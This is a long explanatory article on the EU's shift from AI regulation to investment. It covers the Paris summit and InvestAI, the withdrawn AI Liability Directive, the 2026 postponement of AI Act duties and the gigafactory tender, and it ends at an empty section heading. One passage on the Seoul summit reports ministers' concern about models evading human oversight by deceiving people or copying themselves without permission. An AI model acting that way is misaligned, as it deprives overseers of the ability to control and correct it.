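# InvestAI and the EU's turn from AI regulation to AI investment

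## The Paris summit and the launch of InvestAI, February 2025

InvestAI is an initiative of the European Commission, the EU's executive body, to mobilise €200 billion for artificial intelligence in Europe. Commission President Ursula von der Leyen announced it on 11 February 2025 at the AI Action Summit in Paris. The total includes €20 billion for four AI gigafactories, which are computing centres with about 100,000 advanced chips each, where companies and researchers could train very large AI models. The Commission's term "mobilise" covers both public spending, including money from existing EU programmes, and private money that the Commission hopes to attract.

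Until then the EU had a reputation for regulating AI rather than funding it. But in the same week as the Paris announcement, the Commission said it would withdraw a proposed law on liability for harm caused by AI, and in 2026 the EU postponed parts of its main AI law. This looks like a turn from regulation to investment. How complete the turn is depends on which rules the EU dropped or delayed and how much of the money was new.

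### The AI Act

The main law is the AI Act, formally Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, which entered into force on 1 August 2024. It covers companies that sell AI in the EU, wherever they are headquartered, and grades their duties by risk. It bans a few practices, such as social scoring and the mass scraping of facial images to build recognition databases. It treats AI systems as high-risk if companies or authorities use them in fields the Act lists as sensitive, such as hiring or credit scoring, or if they serve as safety parts of regulated products. The provider of a high-risk system (whoever develops it, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name) must manage its risks, check the quality of its training data, document it and make human oversight possible. A third tier of systems carries only disclosure duties, such as telling people when they are talking to a chatbot.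 Most other software, including spam filters, carries almost no new obligations.

A general-purpose AI model, such as a large language model, can perform many distinct tasks and be built into many products. The Act sets separate duties for providers of these models and stricter ones for providers of the most capable, called systemic-risk models, which regulators identify mainly by how much computation was used to train them.

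When leaders met in Paris, any talk of easing the AI Act concerned rules that companies mostly did not yet have to follow. The bans had taken effect on 2 February 2025, eight days before the summit opened. The duties for general-purpose models were due that August, and most of the high-risk duties in August 2026.

### Competitiveness before Paris

The Commission had taken up competitiveness well before the summit. In September 2024 Mario Draghi, a former president of the European Central Bank, delivered a report on it that von der Leyen had requested. He estimated that Europe needed an extra €750 to 800 billion of investment a year. Draghi anticipated both parts of the EU's later policy, calling for more computing power for AI and complaining that overlapping digital rules, including the AI Act, burdened young technology companies.

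On 29 January 2025 the Commission published the Competitiveness Compass, its plan for economic growth over the following five years. The plan promised to cut companies' reporting burden by at least a quarter. It also listed AI gigafactories among the initiatives to come, but the Commission did not put a price on them until the Paris summit.

Kroet (2025) reported in *EU to mobilise €200 billion for AI investment* that US President Donald Trump had announced in January that OpenAI, Oracle and SoftBank would form a joint venture called Stargate to build AI infrastructure, spending $100 billion immediately and up to $500 billion over four years. On the eve of the summit, French President Emmanuel Macron announced €109 billion of AI investment in France, which he called the French equivalent of Stargate.

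### From safety to action

The Paris meeting was the third in a series of international AI summits, after Bletchley Park in England in 2023 and Seoul in 2024. The summits' subject changed considerably in the fifteen months between Bletchley and Paris, as their official programmes and texts show. The UK government's *AI Safety Summit* (2023) contains the Bletchley programme, the Australian government's *The Seoul Declaration by countries attending the AI Seoul Summit* (2024) contains the texts agreed in Seoul, and the French Foreign Ministry's *AI Action Summit* (2025) lists the Paris themes.

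| Summit | Main subjects | Who signed the leaders' text |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Misuse of the most advanced models; unpredictable leaps in capability; loss of human control; harm to society, such as election disruption and bias | 28 countries and the EU (New Zealand joined later) |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety, innovation and inclusivity as linked goals | 10 countries and the EU |
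| Paris, February 2025 | AI in public services; the future of work; innovation and culture; trust in AI; global governance | 58 countries, the EU and the African Union Commission on the first list |

At Bletchley the governments agreed that the most capable models had the potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm". According to the UK government's *The Bletchley Declaration by Countries Attending the AI Safety Summit* (2023), they thought substantial risks could come from intentional misuse or unintended problems of control, and were especially concerned about cybersecurity, biotechnology and the amplification of disinformation.

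In Seoul, ministers were more specific, describing two kinds of severe risk: models that give non-state groups meaningful help with chemical or biological weapons, and models that evade human oversight, for example by deceiving people or copying themselves without permission. They planned to identify thresholds beyond which such risks would be severe without safeguards, and hoped to have proposals ready before the summit in France. Sixteen companies, including France's Mistral AI, set themselves the same deadline. According to the UK government's *Historic first as companies spanning North America, Asia, Europe and Middle East*, each company would publish a framework for measuring severe risks, and would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep those risks below its thresholds. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio welcomed the promise but said regulation would have to accompany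 it.

The Paris statement, which the office of the Prime Minister of Canada (2025) published with the first list of signatories, sets no risk thresholds and does not mention weapons or loss of control. Most of the text concerns access to AI for poorer countries, jobs, energy use and international cooperation. The signatories commended the two earlier summits and took note of the voluntary commitments made there, but the only specific danger they undertook to keep addressing was the risk to "information integrity". CSIS, a Washington think tank, concluded in *France's AI Action Summit* that the concept of safety seemed to have disappeared from the official documents. That is a little too strong, since the word "safe" occurs several times and one paragraph is about trust and safety. However, the statement no longer specifies which harms are of concern, how severe they would have to be, or at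 what point a developer should stop.

The size of the guest list may be part of the explanation. The British hosts had capped attendance at 100 people from about 30 countries, whereas the French invited more than 1,000 from over 100 countries. CSIS observed that consensus was much harder to reach in the larger group.

All EU member states had voted to endorse the text on 6 February, as the Council of the European Union's *End of Written Procedure* (2025) shows, and all 27 are listed as signatories. China also signed.

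The United States and the United Kingdom did not sign the summit's declaration. A British spokesperson quoted in the BBC's *UK and US refuse to sign international AI declaration* said it lacked "practical clarity on global governance" and did not sufficiently address the harder questions of national security. Michael Birtwistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body, found it difficult to say what in the text the British government disagreed with. The Law Gazette noted that the US government gave no reasons, though CSIS relayed reports that American officials disliked the emphasis on multilateralism, diversity and the environment.

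### The speeches of Vance and von der Leyen

US Vice President JD Vance spoke on the second day, during his first foreign trip in office. Vance (2025) said in *Remarks* that he had come to talk about "AI opportunity" and not AI safety. He made four points: American AI would remain the world's standard and other countries' preferred choice; excessive regulation "could kill a transformative industry just as it's taking off"; AI had to stay free of ideological bias; and the technology would create jobs rather than replace people. He asked Europeans in particular for optimism and warned that his government would not accept foreign governments "tightening the screws" on American technology companies.

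The EU laws Vance attacked were the Digital Services Act, which governs how online platforms handle content, and the GDPR, the data protection law. Neither is about AI. He argued that European digital rules in general burden American firms and drive small ones out of the market. His best-known line on safety was that nobody would win the AI future "by hand-wringing" about it; he said the winners would be those who built power plants and chip factories (The Washington Times, 2025). *Vance Outlines Open, Forward-Looking AI Agenda* (2025), The Daily Signal's sympathetic account of the speech, also reports his concession that not every safety concern would "go out the window".

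Vance did not stay for von der Leyen's speech, which came next, but the two differed less than his departure suggests. In *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit*, von der Leyen (2025) treated safety mostly as the subject of earlier summits, which she said had laid the groundwork, and said it was now time to "act and accelerate". She rejected the view that Europe had already lost to the United States and China. She argued that Europe's chance lay in applying AI to industry, in cooperation between countries and in open-source software.

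Von der Leyen defended the AI Act largely in terms of the single market. She said its purpose was to give 450 million people one set of safety rules in place of 27 national ones, and that safety was "in the interest of business". Directly afterwards she promised to cut red tape, but she did not name a rule that would go. She kept the Act while accepting much of Vance's argument for less regulation, which was that regulation holds back companies. This left the Commission room to loosen the Act without abandoning it.

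### What the Commission announced

Three quarters of the €200 billion was a private pledge that businesses had already announced. The day before, more than 60 companies, including Airbus, Volkswagen and Mistral AI, had launched the EU AI Champions Initiative. The group said international investors had "earmarked" €150 billion for AI opportunities in Europe over five years, according to the AFP report *EU to mobilize $206 billion in AI investment* (Fortune, 2025). Von der Leyen welcomed this pledge and said InvestAI could "top up" the sum by €50 billion.

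The EU's own quarter was not all new money either. The European Commission's *EU launches InvestAI initiative to mobilise €200 billion of investment* (2025) explains that initial funding would come from existing programmes, including Horizon Europe, which pays for research, and Digital Europe, which pays for digital technology. Member states could add money from their regional development funds. The EU budget would absorb some of the risk so that private partners would invest alongside it.

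The €20 billion fund for four gigafactories was the most definite part of the total. Each gigafactory would have around four times as many chips as the AI factories, smaller centres that the EU was already attaching to its public supercomputers at a cost of €10 billion. Von der Leyen told the summit that Europe had set up twelve AI factories, but the Commission's notice that day put the number at seven, with five more to be announced soon.

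The sums are modest compared with the American plans. Stargate's upper figure was €480 billion at the exchange rate Kroet used. InvestAI's total was about two fifths of that, and the gigafactory fund, the part most like Stargate, was about 4 per cent. All of these figures were statements of intent rather than actual spending.

Von der Leyen likened the gigafactories to CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, and the Commission called the partnership "akin to a CERN for AI". As with CERN, many users would share a facility that no single university or small company could afford. The comparison fits ownership less well, because governments fund and run CERN for basic research, whereas private investors would put money into the gigafactories and expect a return. The Commission also promised a European AI Research Council, a separate plan to pool scientific resources that is closer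 to CERN's work.

### Critics and defenders

Safety advocates objected to the statement before the summit began, after a draft dated 30 January leaked. *Leaked* (2025), published by the AI policy publication Transformer, compared the draft with industry leaders' forecasts for human-level AI. Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, expected it by 2027, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind thought it was three to five years away. Andrea Miotti, who leads the campaign group ControlAI, complained that the draft contained "absolutely nothing" on the global security risks of superintelligent systems.

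In recommendations to Macron on 6 February, the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit that works on the risks of advanced technology, thanked him for the summit's "clear focus on Action". But after the statement came out, the institute urged countries not to sign it because it was vague and unambitious, according to CSIS. The Deccan Herald's *Paris summit's AI pinky promises aren't enough* quoted Max Tegmark, the physicist who co-founded the institute, calling it "a step backwards for international and technical collaboration".

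Amodei criticised the summit even though his company had something to gain from governments that favour fast development. In a statement published by Anthropic, he called it a "missed opportunity" that governments should not repeat. His concerns were partly economic. He expected AI to bring perhaps the largest change to the labour market in history, and he wanted governments to measure the effects and eventually make policy to share the benefits widely. Work was one of the summit's five official themes, so on this point he objected more to a lack of urgency than to the choice of subject.

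Bengio's main contribution was the evidence in the first International AI Safety Report, which he had led. Governments had asked for the report after the Bletchley summit, and it came out shortly before the Paris meeting. According to CSIS, he spent the summit going from one side event to another to discuss the risks of the most powerful models. Many companies had written the safety frameworks they promised in Seoul, but none presented one on the stage in Paris, where they preferred to show new products.

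In *The Paris AI Summit*, the Oxford scholars Tasioulas, Cofone and Green welcomed the move away from safety rhetoric centred on existential threats, but they too thought the summit was a missed opportunity for global governance.

In the *Artificial Intelligence Action Summit Press Kit*, the organisers argued that a few private companies held too much of the AI market, and that people around the world did not want to be passive consumers of those companies' products. They proposed sharing the public datasets, open-source tools, training and computing power needed to build AI. A new Public Interest AI Platform would support this work, mainly to benefit countries with few resources of their own. Von der Leyen's gigafactories rest on the same reasoning, since she wanted developers to compete on their ideas rather than on "their access to chips".

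The summit's organisers were worried about who controls AI, while the Seoul ministers were worried about weapons and oversight. The organisers' case is persuasive on concentration, because spreading access to AI reduces that danger and makes public investment a kind of safeguard. But wider access to the machines that train the most capable models does nothing to reduce the danger from what those models can do, and it may add to the number of developers regulators have to watch. An investment programme therefore needs rules alongside it to address the ministers' concerns.

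Those rules were still taking shape in the EU. *We Need to Avert an AI Safety Winter*, a commentary from the British defence and security think tank RUSI, conceded that political momentum had faded in the summit's main hall. But it pointed to promising steps on managing the risks of the most advanced models in the first drafts of the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI. The Commission was sponsoring this detailed work on model safety while its president was playing the subject down in Paris.

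India, which had co-chaired the Paris summit, hosted the next one, the AI Impact Summit, in New Delhi in February 2026. The summit did not return to Bletchley's focus on safety, which was one of seven themes ("Safe and Trusted AI") alongside subjects such as skills, science, social inclusion and economic development.

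## The liability law withdrawn and the AI Act postponed, 2025 to 2026

On 11 February 2025, the day Vance and von der Leyen spoke in Paris, the Commission adopted its work programme for the year. An annex listed 37 pending proposals the Commission intended to withdraw. Number 32 was the AI Liability Directive, a 2022 proposal to make it easier to sue for compensation when AI caused harm. The Commission had designed it as a companion to the AI Act, to cover harm the Act failed to prevent.

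### How the AI Liability Directive would have worked

In most EU countries, a person who sues for damages has to prove that the defendant was at fault and that the fault caused her damage. AI makes the causal link hard to prove, because an opaque system stands between what the company did and what happened to the victim. The European Commission's *AI Liability Directive* (2022) would have changed only the rules of proof and left national definitions of fault and damage alone.

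One change would have let courts order the provider of a high-risk AI system, or a company using it, to disclose evidence about a system suspected of causing damage. Victims would have had to ask the company first and give the court enough facts to make their claim plausible. The court would have limited disclosure to what was necessary and proportionate, with protection for trade secrets. If a defendant ignored the order, the court would have presumed the breach of duty that the missing evidence was meant to prove.

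The other change was a presumption of causality. Courts would have presumed a link between the defendant's fault and the AI system's output, such as a score or a decision, on three conditions:

1. The claimant had shown fault, meaning the breach of a legal duty directly intended to prevent that kind of damage, or the court had presumed it because the defendant withheld evidence.
2. It was reasonably likely that the fault had influenced the output.
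3. The claimant had proved that the output gave rise to the damage.

The presumption therefore covered only the link between fault and output, and the claimant still had to prove that the output caused the damage. Against the provider of a high-risk system, only certain breaches of the AI Act counted as fault: poor training data, lack of transparency, no means of human oversight, inadequate accuracy or security, and failure to correct a system that broke the rules. Failing to file a document with an authority did not count, since it could hardly have changed the output. The defendant could rebut the presumption, for example by showing that its fault could not have caused the damage. For systems outside the high-risk category, the presumption applied only if the court found causation excessively difficult to prove.

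The Commission's proposal was cautious. Consumer groups and academics had wanted strict liability, which requires no fault, together with compulsory insurance. Most businesses called that disproportionate, and the Commission deferred the question to a review five years after the directive took effect in national law. It also declined to reverse the burden of proof because it feared this would slow AI adoption.

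In 2022 the Commission saw no conflict between liability rules and investment. It cited a survey in which companies planning to adopt AI named liability as their most important external obstacle, and estimated that clearer rules would add between €500 million and €1.1 billion to the value of the European AI market.

### A job applicant under three sets of rules

The European Commission's *Questions and answers* (2022) on the proposal included recruitment as one of its examples. Suppose an employer scores CVs with software that the provider trained on the records of a mostly male workforce. The software gives a well-qualified woman a low score, and the employer rejects her.

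Under the proposed directive, she could have asked both companies for their records on the training data. If they refused, she could have gone to court with facts that made discrimination plausible, such as a pattern of rejections among similarly qualified women. Hiring is a high-risk field, so the court could have ordered disclosure. If the records showed that the data did not meet the AI Act's quality criteria, the court would have presumed that this fault produced the low score. She would still have had to prove that the score led to the rejection and that national law compensates the resulting damage.

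Her claim would have been much weaker if a recruiter had made the final decision. The Commission excluded cases in which a person caused the damage after considering the system's advice, reasoning that causation is then no harder to prove than usual. Cristina Frattone criticised this in Verfassungsblog's *Anatomy of a Fall* (2025) because people often follow automated advice without examining it. Frattone thought judges might have narrowed the exclusion by building on the EU Court of Justice's ruling on Schufa, a German credit-scoring company, and treating a decision substantially shaped by a score as the system's own.

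The revised Product Liability Directive would not help her much. It applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026 and extends the definition of a product to software, according to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*. Claimants must prove a defect, damage and the link between them, but not fault. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm this causes, which matters for AI. But the directive covers only death and personal injury, damage to property, and the destruction or corruption of data. In its preamble, the European Parliament and Council ruled out liability for discrimination, invasion of privacy or pure economic loss on their own. The applicant would have a claim only if the rejection had caused harm such as a medically certified psychological illness and she could prove that the software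 was defective.

That leaves national law, where she has a stronger position against the employer than against the provider. Under the EU's rules on equal treatment of men and women, which member states have written into their own laws, she needs only to establish facts that suggest discrimination. The employer must then prove that there was none. However, the EU Court of Justice held in *Meister* (2012) that an unsuccessful job applicant had no right to learn whether the employer had hired someone else, although a refusal to give any information could count against the employer. A claim against the provider would usually fall under general rules on fault, which vary by country.

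Lawyers disagree about how much this variation matters. Peter Craddock, a lawyer quoted by IAPP, a professional association for privacy specialists, said victims of discrimination by AI still had recourse and that national differences usually made little difference to the outcome. Frattone's Verfassungsblog essay gives reason to doubt this, at least on access to evidence. In 2014 Germany's Federal Court of Justice allowed a company to keep its credit-scoring formula secret, but in 2020 a court in The Hague ruled against the Dutch government over a system that scored people's risk of committing welfare fraud. The withdrawal mainly deprives the applicant of a reliable way to obtain the provider's documents.

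### Why the Commission withdrew it

In the annex to its 2025 work programme, *Anhang zum Arbeitsprogramm der Europäischen Kommission für 2025* (2025), the European Commission's official reason for withdrawing the liability law was that there was "no foreseeable agreement". It wrote that it would consider another proposal or a different approach. It gave the same reason, almost word for word, for withdrawing a proposal on patents.

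Vance's speech cannot have caused the decision, because the Commission adopted the list on the day he spoke, and a list of 37 proposals, each with its own reasons, takes more than a day to prepare. American pressure in general may have contributed, as Frattone acknowledged, though she added that the proposal's prospects were already poor before the summit.

The proposal's history only partly supports her. According to the European Parliament's *AI liability directive*, a history of the proposal, lawmakers suspended work until they had adopted the AI Act. The Commission sent an updated version in July 2024, members of the legal affairs committee disagreed in December about whether the law was needed, and the Council had held only preliminary discussions. But the committee held a hearing on 30 January 2025, less than two weeks before the announcement. Axel Voss, the German conservative who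 led the work in Parliament, planned a draft report for June and a final vote in February 2026. Poland, which then chaired the Council, also wanted to continue.

The Commission was therefore predicting a failure that had not yet happened. Maroš Šefčovič, the commissioner who presented the programme, said such proposals were "stuck sometimes for many years", according to Kroet in *Don't drop AI liability mechanism, lead lawmaker warns Commission*. That describes some others on the list well, including an equal-treatment law from 2008, but it is less fair to the 2022 liability proposal, which lawmakers had deliberately set aside and had just taken up again. The Commission's new priority, cutting the burden on companies, explains the timing better than the state of the negotiations does.

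Voss called the withdrawal a "strategic mistake". He argued that 27 national systems would now govern AI liability, which would suit large technology companies and suffocate European start-ups. He told IAPP that the Commission had caved in to industry lobbyists. The Computer & Communications Industry Association, which represents technology companies, welcomed the decision, but that does not show why the Commission acted.

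Industry mainly argued that the law was superfluous because the revised Product Liability Directive already covered the problem. Voss answered the related argument that the AI Act was enough by pointing out that the Act tries to prevent harm, while liability begins only after harm has occurred. Parliament's research service warned in a study that large language models such as ChatGPT might fall outside the product liability rules. Frattone added that these rules do not protect property used commercially, and that manufacturers can escape liability for defects that nobody could have discovered when the product went on sale.

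Frattone thought the proposal's key terms were vague, and because it left each country to define fault, companies would still have needed legal advice in every national market. This weakens Voss's claim that the directive would have replaced the patchwork of national rules. But it would have made cases easier to prove under those rules, so Frattone concluded that victims lost more from the withdrawal than businesses did. Civil-society organisations also asked for a strong liability framework in an open letter to the Commission.

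Šefčovič had described the list as an invitation to debate and said the Commission might keep a proposal if Parliament and the Council promised to work seriously on it. In May 2025 Parliament's internal market committee called the liability law premature and unnecessary, and urged the legal affairs committee to propose rejecting it. The Commission had planned to finish its withdrawals within six months but took nearly eight, publishing the formal notice on 6 October 2025. It has not proposed a replacement for the liability law.

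### The campaign to pause the AI Act

In July 2025 the chief executives of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral AI, asked von der Leyen in an open letter to postpone the AI Act's main duties by two years. The EU AI Champions Initiative, the group behind the €150 billion pledge in Paris, organised the letter. A Commission spokesman answered the next day that there would be no pause and no grace period. In September Draghi called for a pause on the next stage of the high-risk rules until their drawbacks were better understood.

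The US government also pressed the EU to loosen its rules. Bloomberg reported in April 2025 that the American mission to the EU had written to the Commission to oppose the code of practice for general-purpose AI, and in August Trump threatened tariffs on countries whose digital rules he considered discriminatory. It is unclear how much this pressure influenced the EU. The duties on general-purpose models, which fall most heavily on American companies, took effect on schedule that August, and the EU did not postpone them later.

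The campaign's best argument for delay was that the technical standards were late. The Act states many of the duties for high-risk systems in broad terms, and European standards bodies were supposed to turn them into specifications. A provider that follows such a standard is presumed to comply with the law. The standards bodies fell behind schedule, and many member states were slow to set up supervisory authorities. Without a delay, providers would have had to meet these duties in August 2026 with little guidance on how.

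### From proposal to law

On 19 November 2025 the European Commission proposed the delay it had refused in July. Its proposal, the *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2025), was an omnibus, the EU's term for a single law that amends several others. The high-risk duties would have started six or twelve months after the Commission confirmed that the standards and other tools were ready, and no later than December 2027 or August 2028.

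Days before the proposal appeared, more than 120 civil-society groups and trade unions had condemned the Commission's plans as the biggest rollback of digital rights in the EU's history. They objected both to the AI Act's delay and to changes to data protection law, which the Commission put into a separate proposal. In the preamble to the final law, the European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the lawmakers insisted that they were easing compliance without reducing protection for health, safety and fundamental rights.

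Parliament and the Council repaired some of what the critics disliked. Cuatrecasas, a Spanish law firm, compared the successive versions in *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* (2026). The Commission had wanted to abolish companies' duty to promote knowledge of AI among their staff, but Parliament kept a weaker version. The Commission had also proposed letting companies process sensitive personal data, such as ethnicity, where necessary to detect bias. Parliament and the Council raised the test to "strictly necessary". They also rejected the link between standards and starting dates, and wrote fixed dates into the law. This gave companies certainty and prevented the Commission from deciding when the duties would begin, but lawmakers would have to amend the Act again for the duties to start earlier.

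Negotiators failed to reach agreement in late April 2026 because, according to Mondaq's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), they disagreed about Annex I, the list of EU product-safety laws that determines how the Act applies to AI in goods such as machines, toys and medical devices. Parliament wanted to leave far more of this AI to the separate laws for each type of product. The deal of 7 May did this only for machinery, and the Commission must write equivalent safety requirements into the machinery rules by August 2028. For other products, the Commission may limit particular AI Act duties where the product's own law already gives equal or better protection.

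Parliament approved the text on 16 June and the Council on 29 June. It appeared in the Official Journal, the EU's legal gazette, on 24 July as Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 and entered into force on 27 July, six days before most of the high-risk duties would have begun.

| Rule | Original start | New start |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or education | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
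| Duties for high-risk systems built into regulated products | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |
| Machine-readable marking of AI-generated content, for systems already on the market | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2026 |
| Deadline for each country to set up a regulatory sandbox, where companies test AI under supervision | 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2027 |
| Ban on "nudifier" systems and AI-generated child sexual abuse material | None | 2 December 2026 |

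The Council and Parliament both added the ban in March 2026; it was not in the Commission's proposal. It covers AI systems that produce child sexual abuse material, or realistic intimate images, video or audio of an identifiable person without explicit consent. It applies to apps built for the purpose, and also to general image generators if users can foreseeably and repeatedly produce such material and the provider has not taken reasonable measures to prevent it. Users break the law only if they set out to make such material.

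Lawmakers also strengthened supervision by giving the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models, sole responsibility for most AI systems built on a model from the same company or corporate group. The Office also supervises AI within the largest online platforms and search engines, and it can inspect premises and impose fines.

Other changes permanently narrow the high-risk category or reduce the duties that come with it. A component that only assists users or improves performance no longer counts as a safety component unless its failure would endanger people. Companies somewhat larger than the EU's definition of a small business may use simplified documentation and face lower maximum fines. The dates were moved because standards were late, but these concessions have more to do with the campaign to reduce burdens.

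The omnibus left the core of the Act in place. The earlier bans remain in force, hiring and credit scoring are still listed as high-risk, and providers will eventually have to meet much the same requirements for data, documentation and human oversight. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warned companies not to treat the omnibus as a broad pause.

For some systems, the postponement may last much longer than sixteen months. The Act exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the duties begin, unless their design later changes significantly, and the omnibus moved that cut-off date along with the duties. The European Parliament and Council also clarified that once a provider has lawfully sold a single unit, it may keep selling the same model under the exemption. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030, but those sold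 to private employers have no such deadline. A provider could launch CV-screening software in November 2027 and sell it unchanged for years without meeting the Act's standards for training data. Even if the AI Liability Directive had survived, an applicant rejected by that software would have had no breach of those standards to cite in court.

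## From the €200 billion pledge to the gigafactory tender, 2025 to 2026

The Commission originally planned to invest in the gigafactories through a layered fund, whose shares would carry different levels of risk and return. The EU budget would provide the riskiest layer, and the other investors would lose money only after that layer had run out.

If the EU had put €3 billion into the riskiest layer of the €20 billion fund and private investors had put €17 billion into the safer layers, the EU would have borne the first €3 billion of any losses. If the gigafactories had lost €5 billion, private investors would have lost only €2 billion. The EU's share would have come from existing programmes, leaving less money for research.

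When the EU finally invited bids, in July 2026, it offered to become a customer of the gigafactories instead of an investor in them.

### From investor to customer

Companies showed a lot of interest at first. By July 2025, when the Commission planned three to five sites, it had received 76 expressions of interest, according to BeBeez's *European Commission receives 76 expressions of interest for AI gigafactories initiative* (2025). In December the Commission signed a memorandum with the European Investment Bank, the EU's public lender, on financing the sites. By then it planned five sites and expected to open the call in January or February, according to Agence Europe's *Commission joins forces with EIB to make first artificial intelligence ‘gigafactories’ reality*.

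The EU first needed a legal basis. On 16 January 2026 the Council adopted Regulation (EU) 2026/150, which extended the mandate of EuroHPC to the gigafactories. EuroHPC is a joint undertaking (JU) through which the EU and participating states buy supercomputers. Open Future's *The shaky sovereignty bet behind the EU’s AI Gigafactories* (2026) explains that the regulation allowed public bodies either to pay part of the cost of the computing equipment or to make an equivalent contribution by committing to buy computing time.

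EuroHPC chose to buy computing time in the tender it launched on 30 July. A winning consortium must raise the money to build and run its site. It has up to 18 months from signing the contract to pass a technical audit and open. The EU and the participating states start paying only after that, in instalments over five years.

This protects taxpayers better than the layered fund would have. If a site never opens, the public buyers do not pay for it, and if it opens but finds few other customers, the owners bear the loss. The public buyers' main risk is having little use for the computing time they have bought. The new arrangement is less generous to private investors, since nobody absorbs their losses during construction, but they can show lenders a contract that guarantees part of their income.

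At the large sites, about 60 per cent of the public buyers' computing time will go to managed platforms on which developers train and adapt models, and the rest to ready-made AI services for public administrations and small companies. At the medium-sized sites, the time will be split equally between the two.

### What the money adds up to

EuroHPC JU's *Tender Specifications* (2026) provide for four medium and three large sites, each built in two phases. EuroHPC measures their computing power in equivalents of the H100, an Nvidia chip from 2022.

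| | Medium sites (four) | Large sites (three) |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum computing power in phase 1, per site | 25,000 H100-equivalents | 40,000 H100-equivalents |
| Minimum computing power in phase 2, per site | 75,000 H100-equivalents | 100,000 H100-equivalents |
| EU purchases in phase 1, per site | €100 million | €200 million |
| EU purchases in phase 2, per site, if the next EU budget allows | Up to €400 million | Up to €800 million |
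| Maximum EU purchases, all sites and both phases | €2 billion | €3 billion |

Participating states must at least match the EU's contribution, which brings the public total to about €10 billion. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) puts expected private investment at more than €20 billion. Together, these sums account for the €30 billion figure in many news reports.

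The EU has firmly committed only €1 billion. This money comes from the budget that runs to the end of 2027 and pays for phase 1. The other €4 billion depends on the 2028 to 2034 budget, which the EU was still negotiating when the tender opened. EuroHPC estimates that a gigafactory costs €4 to 5 billion or more, so the EU has so far committed 2 to 5 per cent of the cost of each site.

The EU's purchases from a site also may not exceed 17 per cent of what the consortium spends on computing equipment, excluding the building and running costs. A large site would need about €5.9 billion of equipment to earn the full €1 billion. For all seven sites to earn the full €5 billion, their owners would have to spend about €29.4 billion on equipment alone, nearly all of the advertised €30 billion. If equipment made up three quarters of the €30 billion, the EU could contribute at most about €3.8 billion.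 The EU will therefore probably spend less than €5 billion unless the consortia invest more than the advertised total.

The €10 billion of public money pays for computing time after a site opens. Until then, the consortium has to finance the entire cost, including the part that public purchases will later cover. Adding the €10 billion to the €20 billion of private money therefore also overstates how much the public share helps at the start.

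In Paris von der Leyen had announced €20 billion for four sites, or €5 billion each. The new total is about €4.3 billion for each of seven sites. Both totals depend on private investment that the Commission hopes to attract. The EU's firm commitment equals 5 per cent of the Paris fund and half a per cent of InvestAI's €200 billion. EuroHPC expects the sites to be spread across at least seven member states, which may help it win national contributions but divides the EU's money into smaller portions.

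### How many chips

On the day the tender opened, Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI 'gigafactories' in a €30bn bid*, reported that each gigafactory would house at least 100,000 chips. In the tender, that figure applies only to the three large sites, and only after they expand. At opening, a medium site needs 25,000 H100-equivalents and a large one 40,000. EuroHPC estimates that the German supercomputer JUPITER, its benchmark for the most powerful existing AI factory, has a capacity of about 24,000, so a medium gigafactory could open with hardly more computing power than a machine Europe already has. Together, the seven sites must provide at least 220,000 H100-equivalents in phase 1 and 600,000 in phase 2. The phase 2 expansion, which makes up almost two thirds of the planned capacity, depends on the next EU budget.

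An H100-equivalent is also a unit of performance, not a physical chip. EuroHPC expects consortia to install the newest processors, each of which can do the work of several H100s, so a site could meet the 100,000 threshold with far fewer than 100,000 chips. This makes the requirement weaker than the "100,000 chips" announced in Paris. Consortia may build larger sites, but the maximum EU contribution stays the same.

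### Bidders and deadlines

The original deadline for bids was 12 November 2026. In late October the Commission moved it to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids three weeks before the deadline proves little, because companies often submit large bids at the last moment.

On 5 November EuroHPC postponed the deadline for medium sites again, to 4 February 2027, while keeping 3 December for the large ones. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) says member states needed the extra time to complete their budget procedures and commit their money. Some governments were evidently not ready to match even the modest sums of phase 1.

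Several groups had announced plans by then or did so soon afterwards:

- Nokia, the telecoms operator Telia, the cloud companies Nscale and Verda, and the energy storage company Skeleton formed a Nordic-Baltic consortium, as Stan (2026), in *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*, reported. They would spread the computing capacity over Finland, Estonia, Latvia and Sweden, according to Evertiq's *Nokia joins consortium planning AI gigafactory across the Nordics and Baltics* (2026).
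- Spain's candidate site is Móra la Nova in Catalonia. The group behind it includes Telefónica, the construction company ACS, the bank Santander and the Catalan government, according to Economía Digital's *La candidatura española para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026).
- Portugal is promoting the port of Sines, with up to €200 million of public money for computing time. Its state development bank is steering the bid, The Portugal Brief's *Portugal Has Until 12 November to File Its Sines Bid* (2026) reports.

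Some of the preparations came late, including Spain's. In October Spain and Portugal had committed €200 million for the first phase but had not yet reached an agreement on the gigafactory, according to Economía Digital's *España y Portugal, sin acuerdo para la gigafactoría europea de IA* (2026). A large site needs exactly that sum from participating states in phase 1. Spain had secured another €50 million for phase 2, but states would need up to €800 million to match the EU's maximum. The sale of more than 132,000 square metres of land at Móra la Nova was approved only in mid-November, about two weeks before the deadline, according to Segre's *Aprovada la venda del sòl per a la gigafactoria d’IA* (2026).

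The deadline for large sites passed on 3 December. Two days later, EuroHPC had not published the number of bids or the names of the bidders. It had planned to choose the winners in early 2027, but the new February deadline for medium sites leaves little time to choose among those bids. Consortia that sign contracts in mid-2027 would have until the end of 2028 to open their sites.

### American chips and American customers

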